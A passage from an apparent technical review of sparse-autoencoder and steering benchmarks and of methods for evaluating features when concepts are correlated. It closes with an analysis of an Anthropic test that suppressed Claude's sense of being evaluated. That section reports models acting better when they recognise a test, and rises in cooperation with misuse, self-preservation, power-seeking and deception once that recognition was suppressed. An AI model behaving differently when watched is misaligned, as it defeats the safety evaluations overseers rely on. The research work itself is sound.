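4. Make the same swap in prompts about the continent and language of Paris, and check whether the model still answers "Europe" and "French".

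The inserted values come from real text, so this test avoids the extreme activations that made the earlier steering results hard to interpret.

The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the other city's value. The isolation score, Iso, is the share of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2.

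Suppose swapping a country feature changes the country in 80% of cases, leaves the language unchanged in 60%, and leaves the continent unchanged in 90%. If these are the only attributes tested, Iso is 75% and Disentangle is 77.5%.

Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama2-7B, with separate scores for new entities and new prompts. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a few directions such that swapping the activation's component along them changes the target attribute. Differential binary masking (DBM) instead learns which individual neurons to swap. The multi-task versions, MDAS and MDBM, also train on the other attributes:

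loss = (error in changing the target) + (average error in preserving the others).

| Method | How it finds the feature | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | Swaps everything | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | Labels select among unsupervised features | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | Labels select among unsupervised features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute labels | 48.8% | 50.9% |
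| DBM | Results of swaps | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| MDBM | Results of swaps, including other attributes | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | Results of swaps | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| MDAS | Results of swaps, including other attributes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A baseline for these percentages is a swap that does nothing. It would have a Cause score of 0 and an Iso score near 100%, since the test mostly uses facts the model gets right. Its Disentangle score would be about 50%, higher than the SAE's. The SAE can score lower partly because it replaces the activation with an imperfect reconstruction, which may itself change the model's answers.

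Training on the other attributes reduces side effects. When Huang and colleagues swapped the continent feature that DAS had found, the time zone also changed in 62% of cases, whereas MDAS largely avoided such changes. But MDAS trains on the same attributes that the benchmark scores. The test holds out entities or prompts but not attributes, so a high score doesn't show that changing the country feature leaves an unlisted attribute, such as climate, unchanged.

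Some pairs of attributes stayed linked under all five supervised methods, including country and language, and latitude and longitude, but language and continent could be separated. Correlation alone doesn't explain the linked pairs, since Huang and colleagues chose latitude and longitude as an example of weakly correlated attributes. Both, however, are given as a number of degrees.

RAVEL also treats dependence that holds by definition as a side effect. A city in Japan must be in Asia, but a country feature that reflected this link would lose points. Huang and colleagues accept that a perfect score may be impossible for some pairs of attributes, and they regard these cases as evidence of how the model organises its knowledge. The test also misses some features that carry a second attribute. If two cities share a language, swapping features between them can't reveal that the country feature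 also carries language.

### SAEBench: deleting the features for a correlate

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs with eight scores. Several involve no second concept, including reconstruction, automatic descriptions, and sparse probing, which tests how well a few SAE features detect a label. The absorption score detects general features that fail on specific cases. Another score measures unlearning, in which researchers suppress features associated with dangerous biology. It requires the model to keep its accuracy in history, geography, computer science and human aging, but doesn't test harmless biology, the subject most likely to lose accuracy.

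Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests a named correlate directly. One version uses biographies of professors and nurses:

1. Build a biased set containing only male professors and female nurses, and a balanced set with all four combinations.
2. Train a linear probe on the biased set to distinguish professors from nurses. It can rely on gender, because gender and profession coincide completely.
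3. Train a separate probe for gender and use it to find the SAE features that contribute most to detecting gender.
4. Set those features to zero and test the original probe on the balanced set, without retraining it.

The score compares three accuracies on the balanced set:

SCR = (after deletion − before deletion) / (unbiased probe − before deletion).

Suppose the biased probe starts at 65% and reaches 74% after the deletion, while a probe trained directly on profession reaches 95%. SCR is then 9/30 = 0.30, so the deletion recovered 30% of the lost accuracy. Chanin measured a similar score, 0.29, after deleting ten features from a public SAE with 16,000.

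A low SCR score can occur because the deletion left some gender information behind, or because it removed gender completely but also damaged the representation of profession. SCR doesn't distinguish these cases. Each task also covers only one correlate, which is gender for biographies and sentiment for product reviews. Balancing gender doesn't control for other differences between the professions' biographies, such as length.

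Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) doesn't need correlated labels. The evaluator takes texts that each belong to one class, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist or filmmaker, and trains a probe for each class. Deleting the SAE features most relevant to "dentist" should damage the dentist probe but not the others. If the dentist probe's accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, and the other four probes lose 3 percentage points on average, the score for this class is

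0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17.

TPP averages this difference over the classes. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) states the score in this form. The formula printed in *SAEBench* has the opposite sign, apparently by mistake, since the paper describes a high score as good.

The other concepts in TPP are alternatives to the target. The selectivity score in the steering experiment excludes such alternatives by design and covers correlates of the target, which TPP does not test. For example, if the dentist features also encode gender, deleting those features lowers the TPP score only if the probes for other professions depend on gender.

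Both SCR and TPP apply probes to edited activations without running the rest of the language model, so they can't measure how the edits affect its output.

### Do SAEBench's scores agree?

Karvonen and colleagues found that the best type of SAE depends on the metric. At low L0, BatchTopK SAEs had the best reconstruction, and matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven types. But in the usual range of L0, matryoshka SAEs did best on SCR, TPP, RAVEL, absorption and sparse probing. Wider SAEs generally had better reconstruction and descriptions, but for most types SCR scores fell as width increased. TPP and RAVEL scores were higher at an L0 above 400, but SCR scores were not.

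Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage on SCR with Gemma-2-2B but not with the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as profession less well. Training changes can also affect scores unevenly. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), further training substantially improved the sparse probing and RAVEL results of ReLU-based SAEs, but results across the whole suite were mixed.

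Chanin measured agreement by ranking the same SAEs with each score and correlating the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.44 for four very different SAEs and 0.08 for four matryoshka SAEs that differed in only one setting. The second comparison is closer to the choice researchers usually face when refining a method.

With only four SAEs, a single disagreement between scores is weak evidence of a problem. Chanin highlights a correlation of −0.4 between sparse probing with one feature and with ten, but 9 of the 24 possible orderings of four items would give a correlation at least that low. The noise in the scores is stronger evidence. Chanin trained each of the four matryoshka designs three times, and only seven of 34 scores showed differences between designs that clearly stood out from ordinary variation between and within training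 runs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also consider existing benchmarks on language models too noisy to detect improvements in SAE design.

SCR and TPP have more serious problems. When the evaluator deletes 500 features, both scores fall as the SAE trains, which would imply that training makes the SAE worse. With ten deletions, SCR still fell for two of the four very different SAEs. On synthetic data with known factors, SCR's rank correlation with SAE quality was 0.65 with ten deletions and −0.64 with 500. This may be because a good SAE stores the correlate in few features, so deleting 500 also removes useful ones.

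Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP, but also ran an experiment that shows what such tests can add. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a public SAE, so that each feature still detected the same inputs but wrote along another feature's direction.

| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 |
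| RAVEL Disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, ten deletions | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten deletions | 0.046 | 0.004 |

Sparse probing and automatic descriptions use only the encoder, so they do not detect the damage. RAVEL and SCR detect it clearly. The fall in TPP is weaker evidence, because it is only about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the original SAE's score across repeated runs.

Of the scores in the suite that Chanin recommends, only RAVEL tests a feature against other named concepts. Its overall score is stable, with a standard deviation of 0.001 across five runs on one SAE. But its two components, Cause and Iso, each varied by almost 0.02, so gains in one must have nearly cancelled losses in the other. Evaluators who care about side effects should look separately at Iso, which measures them.

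### AxBench: concept, instruction and fluency

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests detection and steering on concepts taken from descriptions of SAE features. It uses 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The supervised methods learn each concept from 144 examples, half of them positive.

In the detection test, each method scores every token, and the highest score in a text is used as the estimate of how strongly the concept is present. The test compares these estimates with the texts' labels. Besides ordinary negatives, it includes texts that use a related word in another sense. For the concept "river banks", one could be about a bank that lends money. These texts test whether a feature detects the meaning or only the word, but they don't test whether it detects the concept itself or another that often accompanies it, such as boats.

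In the training data, the label also correlates perfectly with which model wrote the text, because GPT-4o-mini writes the positive examples and the model under study writes the ordinary negatives. A probe could therefore learn GPT-4o-mini's style instead of the concept. A probe that detected only style would do well on the ordinary negatives but fail on the test texts with other word senses, because GPT-4o-mini writes those too. This cue could help the supervised methods but not the SAEs, which train without these labels.

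For steering, the model answers general instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. Another language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F). The score is their harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5. Wu and colleagues choose the steering strength on half of the instructions and report the score on the other half.

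AxBench's scores for instructions and fluency catch severe side effects, such as repeating one word, but they don't measure changes in a specific correlated concept. Suppose someone steers a model towards science and asks it for a weekend activity. One answer is "Visit the museum's exhibit on volcanoes", and another is "Visit the museum's magnificent exhibit on volcanoes!" Both could get full marks on all three scores, although the second is also more positive. If steering towards science always had this effect, the AxBench score would not show it.

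Prompting performed best on steering, followed by finetuning. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation of one class from that of another. They also did worse than ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering.

Later work disputes how far this reflects a limitation of SAEs. Arad and colleagues raised SAE scores by selecting features for their effect on the output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses AxBench's ratings on Gemma-2-9B to argue that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Neither result shows whether SAE steering changes fewer correlates, because the AxBench score doesn't measure them.

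### MIB: variables in a causal model

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on four tasks: identifying an indirect object, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. In its causal-variable track, the part relevant to features, a participant submits a featurizer and the place in the network where it finds a variable. The evaluator swaps that variable's value between two inputs and checks whether the model's answer changes as a causal description of the task predicts.

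The choice of inputs determines which variables the test can separate. In a multiple-choice question with the usual labels, "fourth answer" and "D" always coincide, so a feature for either would pass. If the second input in a pair uses other letters or reorders the answers, the two variables can imply different outputs. MIB fixes these pairs in advance so that every method is tested on the same ones.

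In MIB, a side effect lowers the score only if it changes the answer to the task. For example, if a feature for the answer's position also encoded the question's style, the model could still choose the predicted letter. MIB therefore tests whether a feature plays a particular role in a task, but doesn't check a list of unrelated concepts.

DAS did best on this track, while SAE features were no better than the network's original neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements in a later competition based on MIB, from methods that used nonlinear functions in training. More flexible featurizers have more ways to fit the required answers, so these gains don't necessarily mean the features are better separated from other concepts.

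### Where other concepts change the ranking

The benchmarks use different models and methods, so only the order within each row is directly comparable.

| Test | Other concepts that can lower the score | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench detection | Other senses of related words | Difference-in-means, SAEs |
| AxBench steering | None by name | Prompting, finetuning, difference-in-means, SAEs |
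| RAVEL, new entities | Other attributes of the same entity | MDAS, DAS, MDBM, DBM, probe and SAE nearly tied |
| MIB causal variables | Variables that affect the answer | DAS, then SAE features, which do not beat neurons |
| SAEBench reconstruction, low L0 | None | BatchTopK, Top-K, JumpReLU, Gated, matryoshka, P-annealing, ReLU |
| RAVEL, SCR and TPP in SAEBench | Other attributes, a correlate or other classes | Matryoshka first, ReLU last |

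SAEs rank below the best supervised methods whether or not the score includes other concepts, so side effects can't be the whole reason. The type of supervision seems to matter more. On RAVEL, a probe trained on attribute labels beat the SAE by only 0.2 points on new entities, while DAS, which learns from the results of swaps, beat it by 7.9.

SAEs also do better when swaps guide the choice of features. Karvonen and colleagues selected SAE features for RAVEL by training a mask to change the target attribute and preserve the others. With this procedure, Chanin measured a Disentangle score of about 0.70 for public SAEs, compared with 0.87 for MDAS combined with a mask, which Karvonen and colleagues used as an upper reference. SAEs scored 0.49 in the original RAVEL experiment, but that experiment used a different language model and more attributes, so better selection may not account for all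 of the increase.

Testing other concepts matters more for ranking methods that already control the target. In the RAVEL experiments, swapping a larger part of the activation generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. Ranking by Cause alone would therefore favour large swaps, up to replacing the whole activation, which scores near the bottom on Disentangle. Including Iso also gives a reason to rank MDAS above DAS, which is trained only to change the target.

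Among SAEs, matryoshka ranks fifth on reconstruction but first on the tests with other concepts, while ReLU ranks last on both. But matryoshka also ranks first on sparse probing, which doesn't penalise a feature for affecting other concepts. Its higher rank may therefore come from the switch from scoring reconstruction to scoring labelled concepts, not from penalising side effects in particular.

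## How to evaluate features when concepts are correlated

No public benchmark tests a feature against every concept someone might confuse it with, so evaluators usually have to build part of the test themselves. The procedure below combines practices from Mueller et al. and Joshi et al. with ordinary statistics.

1. State whether the feature is supposed to detect a concept, match a known factor or control the model's output.
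2. List the concepts that are likely to occur with the target, and measure how strongly each one is related to it in the data.
3. Build test data in which the target and its correlates vary separately.
4. Choose the feature on one part of the data and score it on another.
5. Report accuracy for each combination of concepts as well as the average.
6. Score random features in the same way.
7. If the claim is about control, steer at several strengths and report the effect of every feature on every concept.
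8. Steer pairs of features together and check for interactions.

### Stating the claim and listing correlates

Which evidence could count against a claim about a feature depends on the claim. Someone who wants to filter scientific texts needs a feature that detects science and can ignore what happens when the feature is steered. Steering matters if the goal is to make a model write about science, and Mueller and colleagues found that correlational scores did not predict how selective steering would be.

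A single score can mix a claim about detection with a claim about control. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a score that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses for transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2. A transcript scores high if the model internally treats the situation as a test and this awareness shapes one of its choices. The first condition is about detection and the second is about control, which readings of internal states cannot establish by themselves. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour.

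Correlates can come from the concept's meaning, the data collection method, or the texts that a feature gets wrong. The evaluator labels a sample of texts for each suspected correlate and counts the combinations, because a table of counts would reveal some relationships that a correlation coefficient alone can miss. For instance, very positive and very negative sentences are both emotionally intense, so intensity may be uncorrelated with sentiment even though it depends on sentiment. Joshi and colleagues give the general form of this relationship, Z₂ = Z₁² + noise, where Z₁ is normally distributed.

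If one listed concept completely determines another, scoring them separately is better. Joshi and colleagues found that DCI disentanglement drops in this case even for perfect features, especially when there are few factors.

### Balancing and reweighting

Suppose a collection has 1,000 texts, half of them positive and half scientific, and the two labels have correlation r. The simplest way to remove the correlation is to keep equal numbers of texts from each of the four label combinations and discard the rest. The two rarer combinations each make up (1 − r)/4 of the texts, so the balanced set has 1,000(1 − r) texts.

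Reweighting keeps every text but counts some more than others:

weight of a text = desired share of its cell / actual share of its cell.

At r = 0.8, each common cell has 45% of the texts and each rare cell has 5%. Giving texts in common cells a weight of 0.56 and texts in rare cells a weight of 5 makes each cell count for a quarter of the total. The weighted accuracy is then the plain average of the four cell accuracies. The earlier feature that detects only science has a weighted accuracy of 50%, compared with 90% without weighting.

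The price is a noisier score. If a single result has variance v in every cell, the average of the four cell accuracies has variance

(v/16) · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + 1/n₄) = v / [n(1 − r²)],

where n₁ to n₄ are the numbers of texts in the cells. The reweighted set is therefore as precise as n(1 − r²) texts with no correlation.

| Correlation | Texts in each rare cell | Weight of a rare text | Size after balancing | Equivalent size after reweighting |
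|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 5 | 200 | 360 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 10 | 100 | 190 |
| 0.98 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

Reweighting makes better use of the data than balancing, but it fails when a combination is rare. At r = 0.98, each rare combination has only five texts, so misclassifying one lowers the score by 5 percentage points. Those five texts also have to represent every text with that combination. If all five positive texts about other subjects are restaurant reviews, a quarter of the score depends on how the feature does on restaurant reviews.

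Capping the weights reduces the noise but brings back some of the correlation. With a cap of 10 at r = 0.98, the equivalent size rises from 40 to about 290, but the weighted data still have a correlation of 0.67. Repeating rare texts (upsampling) in a test set doesn't help either, and an evaluator who treats the copies as new texts will report too small an error. Upsampling is reasonable for setting the correlation in training data, as Mueller and colleagues do.

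### Edited pairs

If the data lack a combination of concepts, evaluators can write texts that contain it. In an edited pair, the two texts ideally differ in only one concept. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" could become "The incompetent scientist bemoans the worthless findings". A sentiment feature's value should change with this edit but stay about the same when an edit changes only the subject matter.

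Pairs also give more precise estimates because both texts share most of their content. Suppose differences in subject and wording shift a feature's value with a standard deviation of 2, and other noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 21 positive and 21 negative texts on unrelated subjects, the standard error of the difference in means is 0.64. With 21 edited pairs it is 0.15, because the effect of the shared content cancels out. Reaching the same precision with unrelated texts would require 17 times as many.

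But editing can introduce its own confounds. If a language model writes all the negative versions and people wrote the originals, a feature for the language model's style will appear to detect sentiment. The evaluator can reduce this risk by starting with equal numbers of positive and negative originals and editing each to the opposite sentiment. The evaluator can also include edits that change the wording but none of the listed concepts. If a feature changes as much after these neutral edits as after edits to its own concept, it is probably responding to the editing. Someone also has to label the edited texts for every listed concept, because an edit meant for one concept may change another.

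### What 21 texts per cell can show

The 1,007 test sentences that Mueller and colleagues used provide about 21 for each of the 48 combinations of their four concepts.

The standard error of an accuracy p estimated from n examples is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.9 and n = 21 it is 6.5 percentage points, which gives a margin of error of about ±13 points at 95% confidence. This approximation is poor when accuracy is near 100%. Wilson's interval is better for small samples, and it runs from 71% to 97% for a feature that gets 19 of 21 sentences right. For a feature that gets all 21 right, the interval still extends down to about 85%.

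Even if a feature's true accuracy is 90% in all 48 cells, there is about a 50% chance that at least one cell will show 71% or lower (15 or fewer correct out of 21). An evaluator who investigates only the worst cell will therefore often be studying noise. Reducing the margin of error to ±5 points would take about 138 sentences per cell, or 6,600 in total.

Evaluating fewer concepts at a time requires less data. If the evaluator only needs to separate positive sentiment from science, the 1,007 sentences fall into four cells of about 84, 168, 252 and 503. The smallest cell contains the positive scientific sentences and has a margin of error of about ±6 points at 90% accuracy. That is precise enough to detect a feature that responds mostly to the wrong concept, but a small amount of mixing might go undetected.

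### Twenty concepts and what pairs miss

Testing every combination of concepts quickly becomes impractical as the list grows. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so 21 texts for each would require about 22 million texts. But twenty concepts form only 190 pairs. Each pair has four possible combinations, and the same texts can be used to test every pair. If the concepts vary independently, 1,000 texts provide about 250 for each combination in a pair, which gives a margin of error of ±3.7 points at 90% accuracy.

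One can even balance all 190 pairs with just 24 combinations of the twenty concepts, using a standard experimental design called an orthogonal array. This economy has a cost, which is easier to see with three concepts and four types of sentence:

| Voice | Tense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| active | present | positive |
| active | past | negative |
| passive | present | negative |
| passive | past | positive |

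If the four types are equally common, every pair of concepts is independent. For example, half of active sentences are positive, and so are half of passive ones. But voice and tense together determine sentiment. A feature that ignores sentiment and activates on active present and passive past sentences would have 100% accuracy for positive sentiment in every cell of every pairwise table. On a test set with all eight combinations of voice, tense and sentiment, its accuracy would be 50%.

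Joshi and colleagues use the same structure, in which one factor is the product of two independent ones, as their standard example of a dependence that pairwise correlations can't detect. The exact feature described here is unlikely to arise in practice, but features for conjunctions are plausible. For example, the ending of "damages" marks the verb as both active and present.

Testing every triple would catch this example. Twenty concepts form 1,140 triples, each with eight cells. With 1,000 texts, each cell would hold about 125, for a margin of ±5 points. These tests could still miss dependence among four concepts.

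When a grammar or a language model writes the texts, an evaluator gets better protection by choosing every concept with an independent coin toss. Most of the million combinations never appear, but any dependence between groups of concepts is due to chance. For natural text, an evaluator could train a flexible classifier to predict the target label from the other labels. If the classifier succeeded, it would reveal a dependence that the pairwise tables missed, but its failure would be weak evidence that none exists. The nonlinear probe that Joshi and colleagues used missed a factor that depended jointly on two others.

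### Separate splits and random features

Choosing the best of many features inflates its score. Among 20,000 features that respond at random, about two would classify at least 19 of 21 texts correctly, but those two would classify only about half of new texts correctly. An evaluator should therefore use one split of the data to choose the feature, its threshold and its steering strength, and reserve another for the final score.

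The data split used to select features also needs to be free of correlations between concepts. Otherwise the search may pick a feature for a correlated concept instead of the target, as could have happened when Mueller and colleagues selected features on their correlated training data.

Random baselines show how much of a score comes from the procedure. Features made of random numbers show what score chance produces. A randomly initialised SAE, which Mueller and colleagues include, is harder to beat because its features are calculated from real activations, so they may track concepts without any training. Mueller and colleagues also score the network's original neurons, which shows whether the featurizer is better than using no featurizer.

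Joshi and colleagues put baselines near the top of a ten-point checklist for matching scores. In their notation there are m features, n samples and d factors. The checklist, in paraphrase, is:

1. Calculate m/n. If it exceeds 0.1, don't rely on MCC until you have more samples or fewer features.
2. Report each score for a random or constant encoder with the same m, n and d.
3. Determine whether the factors are independent or correlated, and whether there are as many features as factors, more or fewer.
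4. If the factors are independent and m = d, MCC, DCI disentanglement and R² are all reliable.
5. If the factors are correlated, prefer R².
6. If there are more features than factors, use several metrics and compare with encoders that have m = d.
7. Consult the paper's lookup table for the full range of cases.
8. Don't infer that the features recover the factors from a high MCC if m/n is large or the factors are correlated.
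9. Don't infer disentanglement from a high DCI score if there are surplus features that mix the factors linearly.
10. Use higher-order statistics to look for factors that depend on several others jointly, because no pairwise metric detects them.

Comparing against a baseline is more useful than applying the 0.1 threshold, because a baseline measures the inflation directly and the threshold doesn't follow from the formula behind it. A constant encoder is a poor baseline for MCC, though, because correlation with a constant is undefined.

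The fifth point is sound if the question is whether the features preserve the information, but R² doesn't show whether each feature is separate. A decorrelated test set is better when one is available, because it removes the reason for avoiding MCC. R² also requires roughly 500 samples when features are nonlinear functions of the factors.

The ninth point is hard to apply, because an evaluator who already knew the features mixed the factors would not need DCI. For SAEs, the practical comparison is again with a random SAE of the same width.

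### Steering at several strengths

Researchers who claim that features control concepts need to report the full matrix of effects, with a row for each steered feature and a column for each measured concept. Summary scores such as selectivity depend on how many concepts are measured, but readers can recalculate them from the matrix. Readers can also use it to decide which off-target effects follow from the meaning of the concepts.

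An evaluator should measure the matrix at several strengths, because the relation between intended effects and side effects can change with strength. Suppose a sentiment feature raises the log-odds of "positive" by 2.0, 3.2 and 4.0 at one, two and five times its largest training value, and raises "science" by 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. The side effect is 10% of the intended effect at the lowest strength and 25% at the highest. To compare two features fairly, an evaluator should measure their side effects at strengths that produce the same intended effect. Vectors of the same size, constructed in the same way from unrelated concepts, can serve as controls for the effect of an intervention of that size.

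In their test for interactions, Mueller and colleagues steered at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 times the largest training value. With 11 features and 1,007 sentences, using these five strengths for the whole matrix would take about 55,000 runs of the network. Testing the 44 pairs of values from different concepts would add about 220,000 runs if both features in a pair always had the same strength. With 20 features and 1,000 texts, the matrix would take 100,000 runs and the pairs another 950,000. This is practical when a probe measures the result, but much less practical when the model must generate an answer and another model must grade it. In that case, the evaluator could test only pairs that people are likely to steer together.

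For each pair of features, the evaluator should report the interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. If two features raise the score for "positive" by 4 and 1 separately but by 6 together, the interaction is 1. A single R² across all pairs could hide this interaction.

### Unlisted correlates and impossible combinations

The procedure can only test concepts that someone has listed, but it limits what an unlisted correlate could be. Suppose a feature has 90% accuracy in every cell but perfectly tracks an unlisted concept instead of the target. That concept must then agree with the target in 90% of the texts in every cell, including cells that are rare in ordinary data. Drawing the texts from several unrelated sources makes such agreement less likely.

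An evaluator can also hold out part of the list of correlates, for example by using ten of twenty to choose features and the other ten for the final test. A feature that fails on three of the held-out ten will probably also fail on some concepts outside the list. The held-out failure rate is only a rough estimate of the failure rate on unlisted concepts, because people tend to list the most obvious correlates first.

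When a combination cannot occur, the evaluator should leave its cell empty and compare the cells that remain. The earlier edits from a dog to a cat and from a cat to a chair make this comparison for "dog" and "animal". If a combination is merely rare, the evaluator can still find or write an example to fill its cell.

### Judging features by their usefulness

A different approach is to judge interpretability methods by whether they help with a real task, as Kantamneni and colleagues did in 2025 when they compared SAEs with simple baselines. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) is a newer example. It trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward descriptions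 for being faithful or easy to interpret.

In one of their tests, automated agents audited a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than baselines and could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data. Anthropic, where this work took place, likewise calls the interpretability methods in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 "practical tools" for investigating behaviour.

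The advantages of this approach are that it doesn't require a list of correlates and that it compares a method with the alternatives people could use for the same task. If an audit tool finds the problem, it may not matter whether each of its internal features represents exactly one concept.

But usefulness on one task doesn't establish what a feature represents. The feature that detects only science is useful for finding positive texts as long as positive texts are usually scientific, and becomes useless when that changes. An audit of a deliberately misaligned model has the same limitation if natural misalignment looks different. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also check their case studies with independent methods, which suggests that they don't regard task success as sufficient. Usefulness is a good criterion for choosing a tool for familiar conditions, but it cannot replace tests of separate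 concepts when a conclusion depends on what the feature means, as in the safety evaluation below.

### A safety evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better as a result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), a report released with the model, describes an attempt to measure this effect. Researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested and checked whether it behaved worse.

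They built four vectors by subtracting activations on paired prompts. For the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector, one sentence described the assistant as being tested in a simulated conversation and the other as having a conversation with a user. A second vector contrasted fictional with real scenarios. The other two used prompts from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua and colleagues, 2026). Hua and colleagues had tested the idea in a case where they knew the right answer. They trained a model to add type hints to Python code mainly when it seemed to be under evaluation, and steering made it behave as it did in deployment.

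Anthropic's researchers subtracted each vector at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 equals the average size of an activation in the middle layer. As controls, they used vectors from pairs with unrelated content, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. These are better controls than vectors of random numbers because they come from the same procedure.

| What the researchers measured | Result with evaluation awareness suppressed |
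|---|---|
| Cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts | Clear increase with "Testing vs. Conversation" |
| Self-preservation or power-seeking, and unprompted deception | Smaller increases |
| Research sabotage, framing someone for a crime, blackmail | Stayed near zero |
| Helping to deceive users | Stayed near zero |
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing too readily) | Stayed near zero, as with control vectors |
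| Biology questions about protocols and cloning | No significant change |
| Degenerate or unusual text | Negligible at this strength |

The claim is about control, and several of these measurements can be used to check for side effects, although Anthropic included some of them mainly to look for misbehaviour. The stable biology scores and the lack of degenerate text make it unlikely that steering simply damaged the model. The near-zero rates of blackmail and sabotage suggest that steering did not make the model harmful in general.

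The main gap is that none of the checks in the table separately measures recognition of misuse, which is correlated with evaluation awareness. Tests often contain harmful requests, so a vector for "this is a test" might partly represent "this request is suspicious". Suppressing it could then make the model cooperate with misuse even if its belief about being tested had no effect. Anthropic raises a related possibility, that the model considers whether it is in a test as part of recognising misuse, and would also do so in realistic conditions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi summarises the result as less misaligned behaviour when the model thinks it is being evaluated, which is a stronger claim than the steering test supports.

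Anthropic reports results at only one steering strength, roughly the highest at which unusual text remained negligible. Results at lower strengths would show whether cooperation with misuse rises steadily as evaluation awareness falls. Only one of the four vectors had a sizeable effect. The two based on prompts from Hua and colleagues had the best prior validation but much smaller effects on both awareness and behaviour. Steering removed only part of the awareness. On the blackmail test, a tool that interprets activations still detected fairly high rates of unspoken awareness, so complete suppression might have had a larger effect. This matters for the system card of the later Claude Sonnet 5, where Anthropic describes the behavioural effects of evaluation awareness as modest so far.

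Another possible side effect is that the model notices the steering. The LessWrong post *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* raises this concern and uses the Opus 4.6 test as an example of high-stakes steering. The control vectors address this only if the model notices them about as easily as the vectors being tested.

A later experiment partly addresses the worry about selecting one vector out of four. Anthropic repeated the test on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with three new vectors, derived from prompts about being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. All three reduced spoken awareness and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse. However, the strength was again 0.1, and the new vectors could share the same correlate.

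Testing harmful requests in both realistic and test-like settings would help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Cooperation without steering | Effect of steering in realistic settings |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of a test restrains the model | Higher in realistic settings | Little change, since there is little awareness to remove |
| Considering a test is part of recognising misuse | About the same in both | More cooperation |
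| The vector also contains recognition of misuse | Could be about the same in both | More cooperation |

The last two explanations make the same predictions here, so telling them apart would also require measuring whether the model still recognises the request as harmful. The evidence on the first prediction is limited. In Mythos Preview, some test scenarios produced especially high rates of unspoken awareness, but Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between these and other scenarios. This is only mild evidence against the first explanation, because the scenarios also differed in many other ways. The measure of awareness is also uncertain, because a probe built from contrasting prompts agreed only weakly with judgments based on verbal descriptions of the activations.
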